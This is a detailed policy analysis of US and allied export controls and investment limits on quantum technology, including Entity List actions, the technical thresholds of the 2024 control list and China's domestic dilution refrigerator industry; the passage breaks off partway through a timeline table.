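Until September 2024 the United States had no export controls specific to quantum refrigerators, amplifiers or cold test equipment, although the Commerce Department had asked for public comment on controlling quantum technology almost six years earlier. In the meantime Commerce restricted sales to particular Chinese laboratories and companies, and the Treasury Department prepared limits on American investment in Chinese quantum firms.

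### The 2018 law and the call for comment

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defense law. Section 1758 lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security, including ones not on existing control lists. Officials must first weigh how far other countries have developed the technology, whether a control would hold back its development in the United States, and whether it would do much to slow its spread abroad. Once Commerce names a technology, it must require a license at least for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China has been under a US arms embargo since 1989, so naming any quantum technology meant requiring a license to export it to China.

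On November 19, 2018, BIS asked for public comment in its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The notice listed 14 broad categories, and quantum technology was the seventh. The quantum entry gave computing, encryption and sensing as examples and mentioned no components. The AI entry was much longer and included "AI chipsets." BIS asked how to define an emerging technology, how mature one should be before the government controls it, and how controls would affect American leadership. It gave commenters a month, then extended the deadline in December.

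A definition would also have affected foreign investment. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control* (2018) that naming a technology could oblige foreign investors to declare their stakes in the American companies that develop it. For a quantum start-up with investors in several countries, that could be as burdensome as the export license.

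### Why no quantum list followed

The law's tests probably explain much of the delay. The leading makers of refrigerators and precision lasers were foreign, so a license requirement on American exports alone would have sent Chinese buyers to firms such as Bluefors. Officials could hardly have called it effective.

The act also directs the State Department to propose these controls to the international regimes, which for quantum hardware mainly means the Wassenaar Arrangement. Wassenaar's members cancelled their 2020 plenary because of the pandemic. Agreement became much harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because it required Russia's consent.

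Officials also had to define what they wanted to control. A limit on qubit count is of little use without a limit on error rate, and each type of machine needs different parts. A rule that fitted the machines of 2018 might have missed the important machines a few years later, or covered ordinary laboratory equipment.

BIS could still have tried to control quantum computers without allies. The act allows interim controls, and in January 2020 BIS acted alone to restrict one narrow kind of AI software, used to analyze satellite images. BIS seems to have judged that a quantum rule without allies would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, but this is an inference from the law and the timing. BIS explained the listings in its later Entity List notices but did not discuss the wait for quantum controls.

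### Naming the buyers

Adding a buyer to the Entity List is much easier than writing a list of controlled items. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by Treasury where appropriate, decides by majority vote. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that an organization is acting against US interests. It does not have to ask for public comment, write a technical definition or get allies to agree. Removing an organization takes a unanimous vote, so one department can keep it on the list indefinitely.

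BIS used this procedure for quantum technology in four notices between 2021 and 2025.

| Effective date | Added for quantum work | Examples | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 26, 2021 | 3 | Hefei National Laboratory for Physical Sciences at Microscale; QuantumCTek | Acquiring US items for military applications |
| May 9, 2024 | 22 | University of Science and Technology of China; Origin Quantum | Acquiring US items to advance China's quantum capabilities |
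| March 28, 2025 | 7 | Two Scikro companies; Physike Technology | The same; Scikro had also supplied refrigerators to listed buyers |
| September 12, 2025 | 1 | National Time Service Center | Acquiring US items for military space work and quantum capabilities |

Only three of the eight entities in the first notice, the Hefei laboratory and two QuantumCTek companies, have an obvious connection to quantum technology. BIS's *Addition of Entities and Revision of Entries on the Entity List* (2021) lists the other five, mostly chip companies, for supporting the modernization of China's military. The notice is often described as listing eight quantum companies, a figure that comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Lists Entities Involved in the Support of PRC Military Quantum Computing*. In it, the department said it wanted to keep American technology out of Chinese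 quantum work that might help find stealth aircraft and submarines, break encryption or create unbreakable encryption. QuantumCTek sells equipment for quantum-encrypted communication, so the fear of unbreakable encryption fits it better than the fear of code-breaking.

The main action came in May 2024, when BIS added 37 names to the Entity List, 22 of them for quantum work (*Additions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2024). The 22 included the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, four units of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the computer maker Origin Quantum. BIS also listed companies that supply such laboratories, among them CSIC Pride (Nanjing) Cryogenic Technology and several institutes of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. It also tied two of the 22 to China's nuclear program and three to shipments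 of controlled goods to Russia. According to BIS's *Commerce Adds 37 PRC Entities to Entity List* (2024), the Biden administration had by then added 355 Chinese entries, more than any previous administration.

Physicists in China told Dannie Peng of the South China Morning Post that the restrictions were "unprecedented" and would have a "far-reaching impact." They worried about academic exchanges as well as equipment. The Entity List does not cover published research, but in June 2025 the Pentagon added at least five of the 22 institutes to its register of foreign institutions that it considers a research-security risk (UC Irvine, *Institutions added to the 1286 list*, 2025). American researchers who work with an institution on that register may find it harder to get Pentagon grants.

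The Trump administration kept adding organizations to the Entity List. In March 2025 it added 80 from several countries, seven of them for quantum work, according to BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). Several of the seven look like intermediaries, including one with "Trading" in its name and another with "Import and Export." In September 2025 the administration added the Chinese Academy of Sciences center that keeps China's standard time with atomic clocks, according to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025).

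### Limits on American investment

In August 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, directing Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies. The order was mainly meant to limit the help that investors provide besides money, such as management advice, contacts and credibility with other investors. Treasury issued the final rule in October 2024, and it took effect on January 2, 2025.

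The rule only requires investors to notify Treasury of some chip and AI deals, but it has no such lighter tier for quantum technology. It bans American investment in a Chinese company that develops a quantum computer or produces critical components for one, such as dilution refrigerators and two-stage pulse-tube coolers. The ban also covers quantum sensors meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and quantum networks meant for secure communication or for linking quantum computers.

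The Treasury rule's main exceptions are for publicly traded shares and for small or passive stakes in investment funds. QuantumCTek has traded in Shanghai since 2020, so the rule does not stop Americans from buying its ordinary shares there, even though the company has been on the BIS Entity List since 2021. The rule would still bar them from financing a private start-up in the same business.

The ban probably cost Chinese quantum companies little money. Government funds dominate venture capital for Chinese quantum start-ups, according to Elias Huber's commentary for RUSI. *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that most leading Chinese quantum firms are offshoots of state laboratories and that private technology companies have closed their quantum labs. The ban may matter more by cutting off the contacts and advice that concerned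 the White House, but that effect is hard to measure.

Congress put the investment limits into law in December 2025 through the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The act keeps quantum technology among the restricted fields, adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and extends the limits beyond China to other countries, including Russia and Iran. It gives Treasury 450 days, or until mid-March 2027, to write new regulations. The January 2025 rule applies until the new ones take effect.

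### What a named-buyer control stops

A quantum laboratory needs oscilloscopes, vacuum pumps, cables, chip-design software and spare parts, most of which are not on any control list. Once the laboratory is on the Entity List, suppliers need a license to send it any American ones. The requirement also applies to American goods already abroad, so a distributor in Singapore needs a license to resell an American instrument to USTC.

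The method also suits the way China organizes the field. Most of the work takes place in state laboratories and their offshoots, so BIS could reach a large share of it with 33 names. But the US-China commission assumes that China is hiding the location and progress of its most sophisticated programs. BIS cannot list a laboratory it does not know about, so the method may miss the programs that Washington fears most.

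Foreign goods are the larger gap. A product made outside the United States generally comes under US rules only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value, or if it is the direct product of certain American technology. A refrigerator built in Finland would usually have fallen outside these rules, even with an American pulse-tube cooler inside, because the United States did not specifically control such coolers before September 2024. Listing USTC therefore did little by itself to stop Bluefors from selling to it. Some foreign suppliers may still have refused to sell, in order to protect their American business.

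### How purchases move to unlisted firms

Listing one organization can leave related ones uncovered, as happened with USTC. BIS listed the university's Hefei laboratory in November 2021 but did not list the university itself until May 2024. Until then, a seller with an order from another USTC department had no listing to check it against. Knowingly supplying the laboratory through another department would have been illegal, but a seller cannot easily see where a machine goes after delivery. Origin Quantum, which grew out of the same university, could also buy most American goods until 2024.

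Listed buyers can also get equipment through independent trading companies. In *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), BIS said that two Scikro companies, one in Hong Kong and one in Shanghai, had "a history of supplying dilution refrigerators" to listed Chinese buyers and to defense-related organizations. It did not give the number of machines, their maker or the sale dates, so some sales may have happened before BIS listed the buyers. Even so, this is the best public evidence that refrigerators reached listed buyers through companies that BIS had not yet named.

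The chip industry provides a clearer case. In September 2025 BIS listed two Chinese companies for buying American chipmaking equipment without the required license. They bought it for two already listed subsidiaries of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

BIS (2025) tried to close part of the gap with a rule covering companies at least half owned by listed ones. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extends the rule's suspension until January 10, 2027. The rule would not cover a distributor with no listed owner, which may be the more common kind of intermediary for laboratory equipment.

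The investment ban avoids this problem because it applies to companies based on what they do. It covers a new start-up that builds refrigerators for quantum computers from its first day, whereas BIS has to learn that the company exists, gather facts about it and vote before naming it. However, the ban requires each investor to work out what the company really makes.

### Years of warning

Chinese institutes could anticipate the restrictions from November 2018, when BIS named quantum computing as a candidate for control. Huber argues that the long delay gave Chinese planners and entrepreneurs time to prepare. Refrigerator delivery times suggest that an unlisted institute had time for two successive rounds of orders between the first quantum listings and the main group of listings in 2024, even at the year-long waits that buyers reported around 2019. At the more recent wait of six to nine months,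 it had time for three. Machines already installed would keep working after a cutoff.

The time before a listing mattered most, because BIS's notices allowed only shipments already on the way to be completed. In May 2024, those shipments had about a month to arrive.

There is little evidence that institutes stockpiled. Huber's account covers planning and the growth of domestic suppliers but gives no figures for early purchases. Laboratories also work to annual budgets, and a refrigerator bought too early may be too small for the next processor. Buying spare parts and finding a second supplier would have been cheaper than stockpiling and much harder for outsiders to notice.

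Some warning was unavoidable because BIS must have specific facts about each organization it lists. It therefore tends to act in batches, and similar organizations can infer from each batch that they could be next. But listing organizations this way did not require a gap of almost two and a half years. By 2021 USTC was publishing some of the world's most prominent quantum computing results under its own name, and BIS had already listed one of its laboratories.

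## The allied list of controlled quantum items, 2023 to 2026

Spain, France and Britain had already added quantum hardware to their national control lists, in almost identical words, when BIS put the University of Science and Technology of China on the Entity List in May 2024. The United States followed in September. Together, a dozen governments could restrict sales by foreign makers of refrigerators and amplifiers, most of which the Entity List did not cover.

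### One text, enacted country by country

Matching controls like these would normally have come through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members act by consensus. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). They say this route stalled because Russia obstructed updates to the Wassenaar lists after 2022. By then Russia was a target of Western export controls and had little reason to approve new ones.

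The wording itself still seems to have come from Wassenaar. Nguyen (2025), in *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?*, traces it to confidential talks under the arrangement. Governments that supported the wording then enacted it on their own. The dates below are those of the legal acts Nguyen cites.

| Date | Government |
|---|---|
| February 24, 2023 | South Korea (similar limits) |
| May 26, 2023 | Spain |
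| February 2, 2024 | France |
| April 2024 | United Kingdom |
| June 2024 | Denmark, Canada |
| July 2024 | Italy, Germany |
| August 16, 2024 | Finland |
| September 6, 2024 | United States |
| October 3, 2024 | Norway |
| October 11, 2024 | Netherlands |

The timing of the Dutch and Japanese controls is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* already included the Netherlands among the countries with restrictions in the summer of 2024, so the Dutch may have acted in two steps. Nguyen lists Japan only as planning further restrictions, but BIS treated some Japanese controls as equivalent to its own in September 2024, so at least part of the Japanese list was in force by then.

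The European Union could not act as a bloc at first because its common list depended on what the multilateral regimes had agreed. Article 9 of its dual-use regulation lets member states control additional items themselves, and seven did.

Since Spain's numbers matched the later ones, negotiators had probably settled them by May 2023, more than 15 months before the American rule. Because countries enacted the controls at different times, a buyer refused in one country could still buy from another. According to Cho and Shagina, Britain refused Oxford Instruments a license to sell to the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences, which then reportedly got refrigerators from Bluefors before Finland had fully implemented its controls.

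### Which quantum computers need a license

The American version is BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). Entry 4A906 covers quantum computers and combines the number of working qubits with the average error rate of the controlled-NOT gate, a standard two-qubit operation that flips one qubit if the other is 1.

| Working qubits | License needed if the error rate is at or below |
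|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01 percent |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1 percent |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2 percent |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3 percent |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4 percent |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5 percent |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6 percent |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The limit loosens as machines grow because of error correction, which uses many physical qubits to store one reliable qubit. BIS reasons that a bigger machine can correct the errors of worse qubits, with the tolerable error rate levelling off at about 1 percent at around 2,000 qubits. That is close to the error rate above which the surface code, the most studied correction method, stops working. BIS also controls small machines with very good qubits because it thinks they may be easier to scale up than large machines with poor ones.

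Only qubits that the machine can set, operate on and read out count toward the total, and the machine must be able to link any two of them, directly or through others. An array that only holds thousands of atoms therefore doesn't qualify. The entry also excludes annealing machines, such as D-Wave's, which have thousands of qubits but solve a narrower class of problems.

In practice the table excludes most of the machines that have made headlines. China's 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0 has an error rate of about 0.4 percent on pairs of qubits, four times the limit for its size, so a Western company could export an equivalent without a license under this paragraph. Quantinuum's Helios, a trapped-ion machine launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 percent. It also falls outside the table, because the limit for a machine with fewer than 100 qubits is 0.01 percent. Two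 more qubits of the same quality would bring it in. The limit rises tenfold between 99 and 100 qubits, which is a large jump even for a stepped table, and a manufacturer could easily keep a machine under 100 qubits to take advantage of it.

The entry also covers qubit chips, control components and measuring devices "specially designed" for a computer above the limits. Related entries cover the software and know-how for making those parts.

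### Where the cooling limit falls

The other new entries concern parts, materials and test equipment, and several of them apply to products that were already on sale.

| Entry | Item | License needed if |
|---|---|---|
| 3A901 | Cryo-CMOS chips | Designed to work at 4.5 kelvin or below |
| 3A901 | Parametric amplifiers | Designed to work below 1 kelvin and between 2 and 15 gigahertz, with a noise figure under 0.015 decibels |
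| 3A904 | Cooling systems | Rated for 600 microwatts or more at 0.1 kelvin or below, for more than 48 hours |
| 3A904 | Two-stage pulse-tube coolers | Rated to get below 4 kelvin and to remove 1.5 watts or more at 4.2 kelvin |
| 3B904 | Cold wafer probers | Designed to test at 4.5 kelvin or below, on wafers at least 100 millimeters wide |
| 3C907 to 3C909 | Enriched silicon and germanium | Less than 0.08 percent of unwanted isotopes |

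The 600-microwatt limit applies at 100 millikelvin, and superconducting qubits run at about 20. Cooling power falls with the square of the temperature, so a refrigerator exactly on the line provides at most

600 × (20/100)² = 24 microwatts

where the qubits sit. Vidal Bustamante and Burke's estimate, tens of microwatts for around 1,000 qubits, implies that such a machine could serve several hundred. A 100-qubit processor needs only a few microwatts at that stage.

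The numbers in Bluefors' product names roughly indicate which of its machines need a license. The LD400, a common laboratory model, is rated at about 400 microwatts at 100 millikelvin, below the limit. The larger XLD1000sl, at about 1,000, is well above it. The same calculation gives them 16 and 40 microwatts at 20 millikelvin. BIS says it based the limit on the cooling systems then on the market and aimed it at research on larger numbers of qubits, but concedes that the distinction between basic research and large machines "is not clear-cut." The limit doesn't prevent a laboratory from buying several smaller refrigerators, each with its own processor, so it is a more serious obstacle for a team that wants one large chip in one cold space.

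The 48-hour condition excludes single-shot magnetic coolers. The limit on pulse-tube coolers falls in the upper part of the commercial range. Cryomech rates its PT415 at 1.5 watts, exactly at the limit, and its smaller PT410 at 1 watt. The limit also affects Finnish refrigerators, because American coolers above it now count toward the quarter of a foreign product's value that brings the product under US rules. A cooler alone is unlikely to make up a quarter of the price of a complete dilution refrigerator, so Finland's own controls matter more for those sales.

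### Cold electronics, probers and silicon

The noise limit for amplifiers looks odd until one converts it. Engineers conventionally compare an amplifier's noise with that of a source at 290 kelvin, so a noise figure F in decibels corresponds to a noise temperature of

T = 290 × (10^(F/10) − 1)

The 0.015-decibel limit corresponds to a noise temperature, T, of almost exactly 1 kelvin. A good parametric amplifier adds around 0.3 to 0.5 kelvin of noise, and transistor amplifiers that work at 4 kelvin add 1.5 kelvin or more. The limit therefore covers nearly any parametric amplifier good enough for reading out qubits. The entry does not cover transistor amplifiers at all, even though qubit laboratories would probably find them harder to make than parametric amplifiers.

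The entry for cryo-CMOS chips has no performance test. A simple silicon switch designed for 4 kelvin needs a license just as a full controller does, but an ordinary chip that happens to work at that temperature does not. BIS justifies the entry by saying it expects the cabling problem to force control circuits into the refrigerator as machines grow. The entry does not cover superconducting control chips, like the one Liu's team in Shanghai built, because they are not CMOS. Those chips need a license only if they are specially designed for a computer above the limits in 4A906.

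The prober entry would cover a machine like Bluefors'. BIS justified it by the speed at which a prober collects data on many devices.

The three materials entries concern spin qubits. About 4.7 percent of natural silicon is silicon-29, whose nucleus has a magnetic spin that disturbs the electron used as a qubit. Reaching the 0.08 percent limit means removing all but about one in 60 of those atoms. For germanium, the unwanted isotope is germanium-73. Entry 3C907 covers wafers with a purified layer, 3C908 covers the gases and other compounds used to grow such layers, and 3C909 covers the solid material and its oxides. Sellers already ship enriched material with a certificate of its isotopes, so the limit is unusually easy for a customs officer to check.

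The 2024 rule adds no entry for helium-3 or quantum-grade diamond. Older rules cover both, but Cho and Shagina call that coverage uneven.

### Who needs permission

The worldwide license requirement applies even to Canada and Britain, which normally get lighter treatment. Under License Exception IEC (Implemented Export Controls), exporters can ship an item to a country without applying for a license once BIS judges that the country has an equivalent control on that item. BIS lists the eligible items and countries in a table on its website.

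At launch, only Italy and the United Kingdom were broadly eligible for the license waiver, according to *Trade Compliance Flash*, a note from the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Spain were eligible for certain items. Finland was not included, although its own export control law was already three weeks old. Until BIS added it, Bluefors needed an American license to send large pulse-tube coolers from its plant in Syracuse to its factories in Finland. Approval was likely, but the need to apply shows how closely the waiver depends on when a partner country passes its own law.

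For countries outside the waiver, BIS sorts applications by destination:

- For most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, it presumes approval.
- For China, Russia and other countries that it treats as national security concerns or that are under a US arms embargo, it presumes denial.
- For the rest, such as Singapore, it decides case by case and considers whether the item might strengthen a country in the second group.

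Most other license exceptions do not apply, including the usual one for low-value shipments. Companies exporting quantum items to friendly countries had until November 5, 2024, to apply for licenses or set up their procedures. For exports to China, the license requirement applied from September 6, 2024.

The list of controlled items closed a gap left by controls on named buyers. Before it, a Chinese trading company that was not on the Entity List could legally buy an American parametric amplifier for a customer that was not on it either. That sale now needs a license, which BIS will probably refuse. For goods below the thresholds, the Entity List is still the only restriction.

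Lawyers had expected since 2018 that listing quantum items could require foreign investors to declare their stakes in the American companies that make them. Miller & Chevalier warn that this requirement may apply even to investors from a country with the waiver.

### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

BIS concluded that applying the usual deemed-export rule to Chinese physicists in American laboratories would be "devastating" to the field's future development. More than half of American degrees related to quantum information go to temporary residents, and companies told the government that the shortage of trained people was one of the largest obstacles to faster progress.

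BIS exempted most foreign researchers from the start and gave the rest a general license, which requires no application. The license covers people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in China or another country of concern, including those hired after the rule took effect, unless they are on a restricted-party list. In the same rule, BIS was stricter about gate-all-around transistors, which are used in the newest computer chips. For that technology, the general license covers Chinese staff only if their employer had hired them by September 6, 2024.

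In return, employers must report much the same information about each person as a license application would require. The first report was due within 60 days, and later ones are due every year. Employers must also tell BIS within 30 days when such a person leaves. BIS can then require a license for an individual whose access concerns it. The arrangement creates some paperwork for universities, but it gives the government a register of who works on what without making laboratories wait months to hire a postdoctoral researcher.

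BIS described this policy as open to revision. It asked employers how many people would need licenses if it withdrew the general license, and whether they would move research or factories abroad.

### The argument over the numbers

Before September 2024, no government had explained the export limits. New Scientist contacted dozens of countries that summer, and Britain declined to give its reasons, citing national security, according to Tom's Hardware. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* repeats the French embassy's answer that the limits came from multilateral negotiations. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from Germany's research network DFN, criticizes the limits for lacking a valid official justification and for also covering machines too weak for practical use.

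The physicist Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of IonQ, guessed that governments wanted to restrict machines too large for an ordinary computer to simulate. In *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers*, Monroe called this reasoning a fallacy, since a machine can be impossible to simulate and still useless, and predicted that the rules would stifle innovation. The 34-qubit threshold fits his guess only loosely. Simulating 34 qubits exactly means storing about 17 billion numbers, which take up some 275 gigabytes and fit on one large server. Simulation becomes much harder nearer 50 qubits, where the same method needs about 18 million gigabytes.

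BIS's explanation two months later was an improvement, but Nguyen points out that it cites no studies, names no outside experts, and does not give a reason for each of the eight steps. Nguyen also asks why governments would regulate 2,000-qubit computers when the largest processor, IBM's Condor of December 2023, had 1,121 qubits. Nguyen's answer is that officials were acting on a shared vision of what quantum computers might become, and that the controls partly advertise national ambition. Because the regulated machine did not exist, the controls in effect targeted the laboratories, parts and people that might produce it.

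This seems half right. The 2,000-qubit row is the last of eight, and a much smaller machine with very accurate qubits would become subject to control first. A government that wants to control a technology without stopping current trade also has to set its limit above what companies already sell. But the entries for parts do apply to existing products, so in 2024 the list affected buyers of refrigerators far more than buyers of quantum computers. Nguyen's claim about people fits Europe better than the United States, where the general license exempts most researchers from the control. European law covers technical assistance, including to foreigners temporarily in the EU.

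Others objected to the timing. CNAS (2023) called quantum information science "ripe for restriction" but argued that controls at that point would probably do more harm than good by slowing innovation and handicapping American companies. MERICS (2024), a Berlin institute that studies China, noted that technology-specific controls are harder to design when nobody knows which type of quantum computer will win. The allied list handles this problem better for computers than for parts, because its table applies to any type of gate-based machine, while its parts entries mostly concern superconducting and silicon-spin machines.

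### The EU list and the wait for licenses

The EU replaced most of the national lists in late 2025. *EU's common dual-use export control list set for update*, from the law firm CMS, describes the revision as going beyond the usual adjustment of technical limits into new fields such as quantum computing and biotechnology. The quantum items are in a new "500 series," which, like the American 900 series, marks controls adopted without agreement in a multilateral regime. Britain then aligned its list with the EU's.

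French and Finnish exporters now face the same thresholds under the common list, but they may still get different answers because national authorities decide on individual licenses. Cho and Shagina think the new rules make a repeat of the Beijing case less likely, which is reasonable, since a Finnish exporter now needs a license that a British one would also need. Outsiders would find it much harder to see a difference in how strictly two governments judge the same application.

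The companies complain mainly about delay. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC), the sector's trade association, asked for faster licensing. QuIC also wants South Korea added to EU001, a general authorization that lets EU companies ship most controlled goods to a few close partners, including the United States and Japan, without individual licenses. That request is easy to defend on the EU's own logic, because South Korea adopted similar quantum controls before any EU member did.

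The request for speed is harder to judge, because the complaint about delays is plausible but QuIC's paper has no data on how long licenses take. How much a delay matters depends on the product. A dilution refrigerator takes six to nine months to arrive anyway, so a three-month wait for a license need not delay it if the seller applies when the customer orders. For an amplifier in stock, the customer would wait those three months only for the license, and a customer in Seoul might buy elsewhere. Uncertainty can also lose a sale that delay would not, if buyers fear a refusal after they have planned a laboratory around one machine. QuIC's members know when they applied and when they got an answer, so the association could collect the figures for each product and destination fairly cheaply.

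The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its rule would lead to about 800 more submissions, and that filling in a license application would take just under 30 minutes. Even if all 800 were applications, filling them in would take only about 400 hours. BIS's estimate leaves out the weeks an exporter may spend working out whether a product meets a technical definition, and the wait for a decision.

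### The American rule since 2024

BIS issued its September 2024 controls as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once, invites comments afterward, and does not need a final version to bind exporters. The Quantum Insider's August 2026 account of the American system still relies on that rule and mentions no final version or new thresholds, so the 2024 limits appear to remain in force.

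The main change is that The Quantum Insider's list of exempt countries now includes the Netherlands and Norway, neither of which was eligible at launch. Both adopted their controls within five weeks of the American rule. The waiver gave them another reason to do so, though their drafts must have been well advanced by then.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14413, which calls for keeping quantum-enabling technology from adversaries and coordinating export controls with allies. If the United States alone lowered the refrigerator limit from 600 to 300 microwatts, an American seller would need a license to export the LD400, but Bluefors could keep exporting it from Finland under the old limit until the EU changed its list.

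## China's refrigerator makers, and whether the controls backfired

Chinese laboratories could already buy a dilution refrigerator made in China when the United States issued its control list in September 2024. QuantumCTek, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2021, had been delivering one since the second quarter of 2023. By 2025 at least ten Chinese firms were making dilution refrigerators, according to PostQuantum's *China's Quantum Supply Chain*. Several analysts conclude that the controls backfired by giving these firms customers who would otherwise have bought from Finland or Britain.

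### The case that they backfired

Elias Huber, in a commentary for RUSI, explains how this could happen. Before the restrictions, Chinese makers struggled mainly to persuade laboratories to trust an unproven machine over an established foreign one. A laboratory that can't get the foreign machine has to buy the local one, and then has a strong reason to help the maker improve it. Local firms can also repair a machine on site, while a foreign one may have to be shipped to Europe or the United States, which export rules make slower and less certain. Huber adds that the quantum supply chain is shallower than the one for computer chips, so a newcomer has less to reproduce.

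Huber concedes that the controls slow Chinese research for a time, and that state support and American warnings since 2018 had laid the groundwork for China's refrigerator build-out. Vidal Bustamante said on ChinaTalk that the controls seemed to have backfired within about a year, but described a milder effect, in which Chinese institutes started building refrigerators sooner than they had planned. PostQuantum makes the strongest claim, that BIS did more for the build-out than any Chinese five-year plan or investment fund.

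PostQuantum's strongest evidence comes from Chen Jie, who founded CSSC Pengli, a state shipbuilding group's subsidiary that made coolers for MRI scanners. After the United States put the company on the Entity List, Chen called the list the "Honor Roll" and said that orders were flooding in from Chinese customers who could no longer buy American cryogenic equipment. Huber's argument predicts this, but Chen had a commercial interest in saying so and gave no order figures. The date is also doubtful, because PostQuantum places the interview in June 2023 and BIS did not add the company, apparently under its older English name, CSIC Pride, until May 2024.

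### How good the machines are

Chinese makers usually publish a refrigerator's lowest temperature, its cooling power at 100 millikelvin, or both. Most of the figures below come from PostQuantum.

| Machine | Lowest temperature | Cooling power at 100 millikelvin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantumCTek EZ-Q | About 10 millikelvin | 450 microwatts | Company figures |
| Origin Quantum SL1000 | Not stated | 1,000 microwatts | Company figures |
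| Hefei Zhileng ZL-DR400 | 7.45 millikelvin | Not stated | Announcement by a backer |
| CASQI (Beijing) | 6.6 millikelvin | About 2,000 microwatts | Journal paper, December 2025 |
| Bluefors XLD1000sl | Not stated | More than 1,000 microwatts | Guaranteed specification |
| Oxford Proteox | Not stated | More than 850 microwatts | Published specification |

The lowest temperature a dilution refrigerator can reach matters little, and its cooling power is more informative. China Daily's *GUi-backed company sets new record with dilution refrigerator* (2024) presents Hefei Zhileng's 7.45 millikelvin as a national benchmark. But makers often measure the lowest temperature with no processor or cables inside, and heat already causes almost no errors in superconducting qubits at 20 millikelvin. In cooling power, the EZ-Q is close to Bluefors' LD400 and would provide at most 18 microwatts at 20 millikelvin.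 The SL1000 is in the class of the much larger XLD1000sl and has room for 840 cables, or about 280 qubits at three lines each.

The Beijing machine has the best evidence behind it, because its builders published their measurements in *Review of Scientific Instruments*. The refrigerator, from CASQI, a 2024 offshoot of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics, removes about twice as much heat as the XLD1000sl is guaranteed to, but it uses four dilution units running side by side and two pulse-tube coolers. Each unit provides about 500 microwatts of cooling, only slightly more than an EZ-Q. Combining units is a reasonable way to build a large refrigerator, but it adds parts that can leak or fail.

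The missing figures may matter more than the published ones to a company that wants to keep a processor cold for months. PostQuantum found no vibration measurements from any Chinese maker and almost no reliability data. The oldest commercial Chinese machines have run for about three years, while Western makers have more than a decade of operating history. Nobody has shown publicly how the Chinese machines perform with hundreds of cables attached and qubits running. A national standard may help by giving makers a shared test. 国盾量子 (2026), QuantumCTek's summary of its 2025 annual report, records that a standard for the cooling systems of superconducting quantum computers, which QuantumCTek helped write, reached the approval stage that year.

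Chinese press reports claimed more than this evidence supports. In February 2024, Global Times' *China makes breakthrough on dilution refrigerator for quantum computing chips* (2024) announced "mass production" of the EZ-Q and said it had reached an advanced international level. The Quantum Insider repeated the news with the caveat "if verified." In 2025, China's industry ministry listed 17 quantum tasks to be finished by 2026, including a refrigerator comparable to the leading Western ones, according to Vidal Bustamante and Burke. This suggests that officials did not think Chinese firms had already built one.

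### How many they sell

Chinese makers publish far less about their sales than about the temperatures their refrigerators reach. QuantumCTek sells refrigerators to companies, universities and research institutes, but its annual summary doesn't say how many. Revenue can be used to set a rough upper limit on that number. PostQuantum estimates the world refrigerator market at $200 million to $320 million in 2025. If Bluefors makes about 250 machines a year and has about 65 percent of the market, the world buys roughly 385 a year, at an average of $0.5 million to $0.8 million each.

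QuantumCTek earned 120 million yuan (about $17 million) from quantum computing in 2025, according to *QuantumCTek*, a Shanghai Securities News report (Liu, 2026). That is the price of 20 to 33 refrigerators at Western prices, but the company also sold control electronics and delivered a complete 25-qubit computer to a foreign customer, so it probably sold far fewer refrigerators than that unless they are cheap. Liangyi, which PostQuantum calls the highest-earning independent refrigerator start-up in China, had revenue of 74 million yuan in 2024, enough for 13 to 20 refrigerators at the same prices.

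Judging by these sums, the largest Chinese makers each seem to sell between a handful and a few dozen machines a year. That fits Vidal Bustamante's view that China was not yet building them in the hundreds. Hefei Zhileng claims it can build 60 a year, which would be about a quarter of Bluefors' output, but it may sell fewer than that.

The count of Chinese makers that Zachary Yerushalmi gave on ChinaTalk is roughly right, since about seven firms make refrigerators outside China, but it gives start-ups the same weight as Bluefors. He also said, without giving a source, that China now produces over half of the publications on new refrigerator designs. Even if that is right, papers show how many people are working on a problem, and a laboratory can publish a design that no factory builds.

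A lack of money does not seem to be holding Chinese makers back. QuantumCTek made a small profit in 2025, though it would have lost 44 million yuan without one-off items. But state-owned China Telecom had taken control of the company, and in March 2026 QuantumCTek's board proposed putting up to 2.2 billion yuan of idle cash, about seven times the company's yearly revenue, into low-risk investments. Origin Quantum raised nearly 3 billion yuan in June 2026 ahead of a planned stock-market listing, according to China Securities Journal.

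### Did the controls cause it?

The order of events is awkward for the simplest version of the backfire claim.

| Date | Chinese refrigerators | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CSSC Pengli's parent group approves a project on cooling for quantum computers | BIS asks for comment on quantum controls (November) |
| 2021 | Institute of Physics announces a dry refrigerator (July) | BIS lists QuantumCTek and a laboratory in Hefei (November) |
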